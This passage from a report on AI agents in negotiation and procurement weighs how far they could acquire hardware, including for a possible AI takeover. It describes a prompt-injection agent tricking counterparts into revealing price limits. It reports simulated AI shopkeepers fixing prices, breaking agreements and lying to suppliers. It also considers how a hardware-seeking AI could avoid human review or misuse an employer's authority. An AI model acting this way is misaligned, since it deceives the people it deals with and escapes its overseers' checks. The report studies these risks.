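| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Game-theoretic benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

The agents nearly always made a deal, and together they captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark, and the delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the discount factors. This loss is less worrying than it sounds because a round of messages between AI agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. The loss could become real if every offer had to wait for a manager's approval.

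The irrational contracts would worry a company more. GPT-4o mini produced them in 36.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, while the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced them in only 2.9%. The first two are the only models of the nine that don't reason through a problem before answering. In 109 of the 138 irrational contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. A simple program that calculated each side's profit before signing would have caught these mistakes, so a company that knows its costs and likely sales can easily fix this weakness.

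### Why better models create more value but do not always keep it

Model capability was a much better predictor of how much surplus a pair of agents created than of how they divided it. Liang and Xu examined four causes: model capability, patience (the discount factors), the buyer's demand and who made the first offer. Together, these explained only 7% of the total variation in surplus captured and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Capability accounted for 66% of the explained variation in surplus captured but only 8% of that in the buyer's share, while patience accounted for 7% and 90%, respectively.

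Both sides can gain from a better order quantity, so an agent that calculates well increases the total surplus whichever side it represents. But when the surplus is fixed, every extra dollar for the buyer comes out of the seller's share. If both agents improve equally at bargaining, their gains can cancel out. The split then depends more on which side can wait longer, how ambitious each side's opening offer is and how quickly each side concedes.

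Those last two habits varied by company. When the same model played both sides, the buyer took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then had the three companies' flagship models negotiate with each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Gemini opened with offers that would give it 82% to 92% of the surplus. Qwen, as a seller, tended to respond passively, asking for its costs plus a margin. Both models had captured about 99% of the possible surplus when playing against themselves, so Qwen could reach efficient deals even though it won little of the surplus from them.

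Between two models from the same company, the better one did get more of the surplus. A GPT-5 mini buyer got 35% when the seller was GPT-5.2, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% when the seller was GPT-5 mini.

The agents also exploited a strong position less than theory predicts. When the buyer was much more patient than the seller, the buyer's share of the surplus should have been about 91%, but AI buyers took only 71%. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of four language models with human negotiators, similarly found that people adapted to leverage but the models largely did not. It also found that better models were no better at negotiating. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and Xu's results on errors and surplus captured, but more consistent with their finding that capability has little effect on how the surplus is split.

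Other comparisons with people are more favourable to AI. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games. The two groups achieved similar total surplus, though the models traded more conservatively. In *PieArena*, which uses cases from MBA negotiation courses, agents its developers built outperformed trained Yale MBAs.

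### A competition to write the best instructions

Liang and Xu gave all the models much the same instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, instead ran every agent on GPT-4o mini and let people compete to write the best instructions for it. Liang and Xu report that the competition grew to 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. The agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. In the first two, they could trade concessions on one issue for gains on another.

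Vaccaro and colleagues had another AI model score the instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they got less from it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. These results are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

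The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before each negotiation by working out its goals, the value of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Negotiation courses have long taught this, but an AI agent can do it for every contract, including those too small to justify a human buyer's time.

Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", tricked its counterparts with a form of prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to an AI system through text that it reads. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and promising that the answers would stay hidden. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% on its counterparts' ratings.

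A supplier can use this trick to get a company's AI buyer to reveal the most it will pay. A supplier that knows the buyer will pay $200 has no reason to offer $195. Stronger models may resist this particular message better than GPT-4o mini did. A company could keep its price limit out of the agent's instructions and have a separate program approve or reject the final price.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods instead of the invented ones in those experiments. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

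Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four markets, counting the real one, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

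The people with weaker agents hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A company might notice more easily, since it can compare prices across many orders. But if it orders a custom-built machine with no market price, its managers could be in much the same position as the owner of the bike.

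In Project Deal, an agent's instructions mattered much less than its model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. This seems to conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' results. But Project Deal was small, its buyers and sellers were coworkers, and an instruction to "lowball" is much simpler than NegoMate's preparation.

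One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had correctly inferred his taste from a short interview, but it had no information about what he owned. A company's purchasing agent would need access to stock records to avoid the same mistake.

### Walmart's small contracts

Companies were using AI to negotiate with suppliers before today's language models existed. The best-documented case is Walmart, which licensed software from Pactum in 2019. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because negotiating would have cost more in buyers' time than it saved. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), co-written by the Walmart executive who revived the project, describes what happened when a chatbot negotiated with some of these suppliers.

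Walmart first tested the chatbot in a three-month trial in Canada in 2021. The chatbot asked suppliers for discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer them 30 to 90 days' notice if Walmart ended the contract, or a chance to sell Walmart more. Of 89 suppliers, 64% reached an agreement, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart improved the scripts and expanded to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of suppliers and saved an average of 3%.

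These are good results for a narrow job. Walmart's buyers chose from suppliers the company had already approved and decided which concessions the chatbot could trade. Lawyers checked the script and the contract. The purchases were things like shopping carts and fleet services, which Walmart uses but does not sell. Walmart also picked suppliers whose terms had clear room for improvement, and there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show whether a human buyer would have done better.

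Other figures come from Pactum itself and deserve more caution. In Fortune (2021), its co-founder said customers such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Pactum's *Capture savings* states that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred the software to a human negotiator. The closest figure in Harvard Business Review is that 83% of the suppliers who reached a deal found the system easy to use. That is a weaker finding, and it excludes suppliers who did not reach a deal. Several suppliers said they would still have liked to negotiate face to face.

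The contracts are small. In an interview with Pactum, Procurement Magazine (2026) describes companies that focus on their 50 largest suppliers and mostly neglect another 10,000, on which they spend hundreds of millions in total. If that total is $500 million, the average supplier accounts for $50,000, and a 3% saving on that is worth $1,500.

Human approval varies. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart lets AI negotiate restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items with no human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance contracts. (Whether an AI's agreement legally binds a company is a separate question.)

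Newer products do more of the buyer's analysis. Duvo.ai's software estimates what an item should cost, based on materials, labour, transport, packaging and an acceptable margin for the supplier, then accepts or rejects the supplier's price by email. The company's chief executive said in Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) that nobody should expect full autonomy. The software hands the negotiation to a person if a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers.

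### Contracts worth hundreds of millions

A large physical buildout, such as a data centre, depends on a different kind of contract. An order for chips or power equipment can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the buyer may have only a few possible suppliers. Even in its interview with Pactum, Procurement Magazine leaves strategic suppliers and major contracts to human judgement. Revilla and Saenz also expect people to keep handling high-stakes negotiations.

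This division of labour is weak evidence that AI could not handle large contracts, because companies have little reason to save on labour there. Five buyers at the average US wage cost about $420,000 a year, less than 0.1% of a $500 million contract. Replacing them would save their employer almost nothing, and one bad clause could lose it a great deal. With a $50,000 supplier, however, a human negotiator may cost more than they are likely to save.

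But Walmart's results don't show that AI could handle large contracts either. Its chatbot traded payment dates for notice periods, and did not have to persuade a chipmaker to reserve factory capacity for next year. When goods are scarce, the supplier chooses among customers, and it may care more about who will still be buying in five years than about a slightly higher price. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves. A buyer who badly needs transformers is in that position, and good bargaining technique has limited power to change that.

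An AI system that wanted hardware more than profit could tolerate bad bargains. With a fixed budget, paying 10% more for each chip means getting about 9% fewer chips. So reaching a deal matters more to the takeover argument than getting a good share of the surplus. The agents in Liang and Xu's tests were most reliable at reaching deals. Overpaying is risky if someone reviews the prices, because a strange purchase may attract questions.

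### Paperwork or judgement

People who work in procurement disagree about how much of the job AI can do. The accounts that Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman collected mostly support the view that it does the paperwork. Sam said that AI took over his lookups and cross-checks but never the judgement. He still had to decide if slower, cheaper sea freight made sense, which depended on whether anyone was waiting for the part, and he had to ask a person why a price had changed. Cengiz Gezer, who places buyers inside Chinese factories, said that buyers save money by knowing whether the material matches its certificate and whether another customer has already booked the factory's capacity.

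Mike Wynn, a partner at a purchasing consultancy, doubts that AI can take over even the paperwork reliably. He considers it unreliable when data is messy or incomplete, information is spread across several systems, or exceptions are common, and he thinks this describes most of procurement. If he is right, companies that cut staff after automating the simple cases will have too few people left for the difficult ones.

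The best evidence on the other side is that AI agents make good decisions when they have the facts. The flagship models that Liang and Xu tested chose quantities and payments that captured nearly all the available surplus, even though they didn't know everything their counterparts knew. Duvo.ai's cost estimates involve analysis that companies pay experienced buyers to do. Many of the practitioners also have a stake in the answer. Gezer's business supplies human buyers, and procurement staff have an interest in believing that their judgement is hard to replace.

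These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because Liang and Xu gave their agents the costs, prices and odds, whereas Sam and Gezer describe the work of finding such things out. An AI agent could do some of that work remotely. With access to a company's production schedule, it could see whether anyone was waiting for a part, and it could email the supplier to ask why a price had risen. Someone may still need to be in the building to check a steel delivery against its certificate or to see whether a factory is already running at full capacity.

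Suppliers also have to be willing to respond. A Thunderbird business-school case on Walmart and Maersk describes both savings and difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, suppliers bidding to replace a competitor often suspect that automated negotiations exist only to push down the current supplier's price. A supplier that believes this may send a careless quote or none, which leaves the buyer with fewer alternatives and a worse reservation price.

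## Doing the whole job: occupational task tests and AI-run shops

An AI agent that handles a company's purchasing has to negotiate well, notice when stock is low, place orders, chase deliveries and dispute wrong invoices, and it has to keep doing this for months. Researchers have tested AI on the whole job mainly by comparing AI models with professionals on substantial pieces of office work, and by putting AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real.

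### How small errors add up

Take a purchase with nine steps, like the generator order described above, and suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, then:

chance of no error in n steps = 0.99ⁿ

The chance of completing one purchase without an error is about 91%. A hundred purchases take 900 steps, and the chance of completing them all without an error is about 0.01%. On average, the company would have to deal with nine errors.

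People make mistakes at work too, and companies survive because someone catches and corrects most of them. The table shows what happens if a check catches and corrects 90% of the agent's errors.

| Setup | Errors left per step | Expected errors in 900 steps | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 9 | 0.01% |
| One check | 0.1% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Two independent checks | 0.01% | 0.09 | 91% |

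One such check helps as much as making the agent ten times more accurate. But a second check only helps this much if it catches errors that the first one missed. In the Beer Game, asking the same model 100 times barely steadied its orders, probably because the replies shared faults. Timing also matters, because an accountant can correct a wrong invoice a week later but may not be able to recover a payment to a fraudster.

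A test of single steps therefore does not measure how well an agent would perform over a year, which also depends on how many of its mistakes someone catches in time.

### GDPval's tests of buyers, clerks and managers

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) put together 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 of them. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations in each sector with the largest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital.

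OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers three occupations that bear directly on obtaining physical goods: buyers and purchasing agents; shipping, receiving and inventory clerks; and general and operations managers. It also covers order clerks and project management specialists, but not purchasing managers or logisticians.

For each task, a professional with at least four years in the occupation (14 on average) wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed, and produced the finished document or spreadsheet. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI has published the 220 tasks used in the comparison, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

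Other professionals in the same occupation received the request and ranked a set of unlabelled deliverables. One comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per model on each task and had three people grade each attempt, which gave nine comparisons. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, so a fair part of any score reflects the graders' taste. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

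In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Results varied widely between occupations. Gizmodo reports that Opus 4.1 won or tied 76% of the time on the work of shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, but only 17% on that of industrial engineers. GDPval lists buyers under manufacturing along with both of these occupations, so the manufacturing average would be a poor guide to how well models do buyers' work. In retail trade, the sector that includes general and operations managers, the strongest models came close to matching the professionals. The published set has only five tasks per occupation, so one unusually easy task could raise the score for clerks or buyers by many points.

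Scores have risen quickly since then. A later conference poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues lists the top model at about 74%. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 at its release, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The testing company Artificial Analysis rates models against one another on the GDPval tasks, giving them a web browser and a computer to work on. It compares their results and calculates Elo ratings, the system used in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1,748. Under the usual Elo formula, that 254-point gap means the newer model should win about 81% of comparisons with the older one. GPT-5.5 had already matched or beaten professionals most of the time.

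Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an updated version with a different scale, rates Claude Opus 5.5 highest at 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. These three are effectively level, since the margins of error are about 26 points. The ratings don't include a human competitor, but models this far ahead of GPT-5.5 are probably no worse than professionals at the same tasks.

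### What a one-off deliverable leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that depend on communicating with other people, using a company's own software or applying a lot of tacit knowledge (unwritten practical know-how). Such tasks make up much of a buyer's job. A GDPval task might ask for a comparison of three bids, but it would not require getting the suppliers to bid or finding out why one of them has stopped answering.

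The tasks also come with clear instructions. Graders judged 89% of them well specified. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may be better at this, but the experiment shows that a model's score depends partly on a human having written that context into the instructions.

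A good average can also hide a few very bad results. Other experts reviewed the cases in which GPT-5 lost to the professional and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, so nearly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. Most of its other losing work was usable but weaker than the professional's. A company could accept many slightly clumsy reports in return for speed, but a purchasing department that used GPT-5 for 500 such tasks a year would face about nine catastrophic results unless someone caught them.

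Catching them takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a company needs if an expert reviews the model's work and redoes whatever isn't good enough:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

Here w is the share of the model's work that is good enough. The professional took 404 minutes on average, the review took 109 minutes and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%, the total is 360 minutes, only slightly less than the professional would take alone. If w rises to 85%, the total falls to about 174 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as the professional. Even a model that never failed would be only 3.6 times as fast, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes on the review. As models get better, most of the remaining time goes to checking their work, and companies will be tempted to check less.

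Some newer tests give agents longer pieces of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which agents carry out tasks across simulated business software. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, had scored 18.1%. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%. These scores are not directly comparable with GDPval's, but they suggest that models still find it harder to finish a whole workflow than to produce one good document, and that the gap is closing fast.

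### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built Vending-Bench 2 to test whether an agent can run a business for a year. The agent manages a simulated vending machine. It decides what to stock, finds suppliers by searching the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarises the settings. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It cannot reverse a payment. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than the model can process at once, so the agent has to keep notes and set itself reminders. It also pays $100 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it writes. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000, so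 an agent can lose money by thinking too long.

Some suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are hostile and quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one thing and then try to sell another. Even honest suppliers can deliver late or go out of business. This makes it a better test of procurement than most of the negotiation experiments.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists each model's average result over five runs and cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000. The estimate assumes earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, leaving two months to find good suppliers and products. It is not a human player's score, and a real person might well earn less.

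According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Both started with $500. Claude's average is about 13% of the estimate for a strong strategy.

Later models have not always done better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus models and wired money to scam suppliers. The later Claude Fable 5 also underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence's digest of Andon Labs news. Yet Opus 4.8 was rated higher than GPT-5.5 on GDPval tasks (1,600 against 1,494), and graders had found GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's about 85% of the time. So a model can write procurement documents to a professional standard and still pay scam suppliers.

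In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compete as retailers for scarce goods over six rounds. Each model started with 22,500 units of money, bid against the others for stock, and then set prices and wrote slogans to attract customers. Across ten repetitions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104, while many of the others barely broke even. One Qwen model never made a valid bid because it got the format wrong.

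Model size was a poor predictor of success in Market-Bench. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, earned about as much as GPT-4o and twelve times as much as DeepSeek V3.2, which is nearly fifty times larger. All the models tested are now old, so the exact ranking matters little. But in any market where buyers bid for the same limited supply, a modest advantage in skill can win one buyer most of the goods. AI chips are often scarce, though chipmakers do not simply sell to the highest bidder.

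### Price-fixing, broken agreements and lies to suppliers

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under pseudonyms for a simulated year on a busy San Francisco street. They soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

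Opus 5 also broke the most agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 11 broken truces by Opus 5 across all runs, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

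A Japanese summary by TechFeed adds that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. Opus 5 also set up as a wholesaler without being instructed to, and offered a competitor bulk discounts if it followed Opus 5's retail prices.

The agents' treatment of suppliers matters more for procurement. Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get a better price. Claude Opus 4.6 had done the same, and according to Claude World, a third-party site about Claude, it also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but Opus 4.6 had been ordering from others and placed only one more order. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 likewise claimed to have a lower quote from another distributor. In other Andon Labs business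 simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Human buyers also bluff about rival quotes, and some suppliers expect it, but the agents went further. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later. If an AI buyer behaved like this in real life, its employer could lose its suppliers' trust or be fined for breaking competition law.

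It is unclear how much the dishonesty helped. Opus 4.8 mostly gave up deception and did badly, which fits the idea that lying helps. But Fable 5 went back to lying and still underperformed, and Opus 4.8's losses to scammers came from believing their lies rather than from its own honesty.

The agents may have behaved this way only because they knew that the business wasn't real. People who rob banks in video games don't usually rob real ones, and a model that has recognised a simulation might reasonably treat it as a game in which lying is allowed. But according to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks nobody has established that AI models separate a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people separate games from life. A real purchasing agent would also use emails and payment tools much like the simulated ones, so it might have few ways to tell the two apart.

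The opposite worry is that a model will behave better than usual when it suspects a test. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic used standard audits, while Andon Labs gave the model a profit target and rivals.

These results give the takeover argument some evidence about motive, which buying skill alone does not establish. All of these agents were pursuing a goal that Andon Labs had given them, and none sought chips or power for itself. Still, the results show that an agent with an ordinary commercial goal can recognise a legal limit and then look for a way around it. An agent with a more harmful goal could use the same methods.

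### Project Vend

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet manage a small but real self-service shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. Staff called the agent Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, the company's messaging system.

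Claudius lost money. Particle's *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* lists repeated pricing mistakes and an invented payment account. Employees talked the agent into selling them novelty tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. On April 1 it insisted that it was a person wearing a blazer who could hand-deliver products, and sent panicked messages to security staff. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

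Anthropic praised the agent for finding suppliers. When employees asked for unusual items, it searched the web and quickly found companies that sold them, including two sellers of a Dutch speciality. But it struggled to decide which goods were worth buying and what to charge, especially when customers pushed it.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Anthropic moved the agent to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it software to track customers, orders and stock. It also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash and another agent, Clothius, to design merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also describes the business as finally profitable,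 though it still ran into legal problems and people could still manipulate it.

Better models were only part of the reason. Anthropic kept changing the tools and the organisation while the business was running, so nobody can separate the effect of the new models from the work of the people who redesigned the shop. The amounts were also small. AllMind's *Project Vend* mentions a third-quarter revenue goal of $15,000, of which the business had at one point reached $2,649.

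A test in December 2025 had a worse result. Wall Street Journal journalists and Anthropic's testers set up a kiosk with one agent to run it, given $1,000 to spend, and another as chief executive. Futurism reports that the agent running the kiosk ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. It found things to buy with little difficulty, as in the first phase of Project Vend, and the chief executive agent evidently did not stop it.

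### Shops with a lease and staff

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' combined sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

The company then moved on to businesses with their own premises. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and an agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona has closed business deals, hosted events and brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, roughly $4,000 to $5,000. Mona accepted a loss on one event for the publicity. Sales of that size would cover little of a café's rent and wages, so the café is better evidence that an agent can keep a business open than that it can run one profitably.

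In all of these businesses, people did things that the agent could not do for itself.

| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Signing the lease | People at Andon Labs |
| Formally employing the staff | Andon Labs |
| Restocking the vending machines | Andon Labs' staff, for a fee |
| Helping to place orders | Andon Labs' staff, when an agent asked |
| Providing the money to start with | Andon Labs or Anthropic |
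| Choosing the AI model, adding tools and reorganising the agents | Anthropic and Andon Labs |

The items on this list differ in how much they limit an AI. Restocking is cheap, and an agent with some money can hire someone to do it. AI-directed human labour, meaning people doing physical work under detailed instructions from an AI, may not be hard to arrange on this scale. Leases and employment contracts limit an AI more, because a landlord or a worker needs a person or company to hold responsible. Andon Labs willingly filled that role, but an agent acting against its owner's wishes would have to find someone else or deceive the owner into filling it.

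When Claudius failed, Anthropic's engineers investigated why and built a better system (last row). An AI system trying to acquire hardware on its own would have to do that work itself, or fail without a second chance.

### From snacks to AI chips

An order for 4,800 AI chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $144 million, about 10,000 times the sales of all seven vending machines. Whether an agent that can run a snack shop could handle such an order depends partly on the kind of mistakes it makes.

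In some ways the larger purchase is harder. A shopkeeping agent finds out within days whether its drinks sell, and a bad order costs it perhaps $50, while a buyer of chips with a 30-week lead time may not discover a mistake for half a year. The chip buyer also has fewer chances to learn, and a dishonest supplier has far more to gain by deceiving it. A company should not trust millions of dollars to an agent that believes scammers when a few hundred are at stake.

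But a company can also afford much more checking on a large purchase. In GDPval, an expert's review of one piece of work cost about $86 on average. Many snack orders are worth less than that, so nobody will review them, and the agent's errors pile up as in the first row of the table above. For an order worth $144 million, the company could pay a hundred experts to review it for a tiny fraction of the order's price. The seller's engineers would probably check it too, to avoid shipping the wrong thing. With several independent checks, even a rather unreliable agent could safely take part in very large purchases. The failures of AI shopkeepers are therefore weaker evidence against AI in large-scale procurement than they seem.

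They are better evidence about an AI that buys in secret. The people who check a large order for mistakes might also ask what the chips are for, so an agent that wanted to hide its purpose would have to avoid that review or get other AI agents to do it. The kiosk's AI chief executive gives little reason to expect that AI reviewers would do this well. The agent would then make its largest purchases under much the same conditions as the vending machine, with nobody to catch its errors. This would protect people less as those errors became rarer, and scores for longer workflows have been rising within months.

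## Authority to spend: money, legal standing and the checks sellers make

Even if an AI agent handled the $144 million chip order described above well, the supplier would not ship without money and a customer it could sue if the payments stopped. A shop that sells a $20 cable by card hardly needs to know who the customer is. Sellers check buyers more carefully when the price is high, when they must start production before the buyer has paid in full, or when a government restricts the goods.

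### Delegated authority and independent action

An AI agent can pass these checks most easily by acting for a company that has already passed them. The alternative is to act without a lawful principal, meaning a person or company that has agreed to answer for what the AI does. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would be in that position.

| What a large purchase needs | AI agent with a company's delegated authority | AI with no lawful principal |
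|---|---|---|
| Money | The company's budget, up to the agent's limit | Whatever it can earn, steal or persuade people to give it |
| A party bound by the contract | The company | Nobody, unless a person or company acts as a front |
| A bank account | The company's existing account | None until a bank has identified a customer |
| Credit | The company's payment record | No record, so suppliers will want payment in advance |
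| Licences for restricted goods | The company's licences and compliance staff | None |
| Internal approval | Managers, accountants and auditors | Not needed |

An agent inside a company benefits from the company's reputation, which may have taken decades to build, and is limited mainly by its spending limit and the people who review its work. An independent AI has no manager to approve its purchases, but it has to satisfy banks and suppliers without an established reputation.

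It would also need a lot of money. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* mentions one purchase of 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 per server. The combined sales of Andon Labs' seven office vending machines would pay for about a twentieth of one server. An AI might earn much more by writing software, or it might steal money, though the victims would try to trace it. Just 0.1% of Microsoft's capital investment in its latest fiscal year would pay for all 27 servers, so misusing an employer's authority looks like a much shorter route to hardware than starting with nothing.

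An independent AI could also persuade or pay someone to sign on its behalf. Andon Labs openly signed the lease for its agent's shop. A person who signed secretly for an AI would take on its debts and perhaps criminal liability for what it did.

### Contracts that software makes

US law already accepts contracts that no human has read. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Michigan's act is a version of the model *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. The federal E-SIGN Act applies there too, and it protects contracts made through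 electronic agents as long as each agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

The term "electronic agent" is slightly misleading. An employer can sue a human purchasing agent for breaking its instructions, but the model law's official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds its user responsible for the results. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw that AI might one day make software autonomous and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

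UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, has a newer text for the same purpose, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). It wrote the law partly because an AI system's actions can be hard to explain or to trace to what any particular party wanted. The law covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models often do. Its central rule is that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. A party that breaks a legal duty also cannot escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. The Model Law is a template and has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

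### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a company tells its AI agent to buy 3,500 power supplies for no more than $200 each, and the agent agrees to pay $230 each. The mistake costs $105,000, and either the company or the supplier has to bear it.

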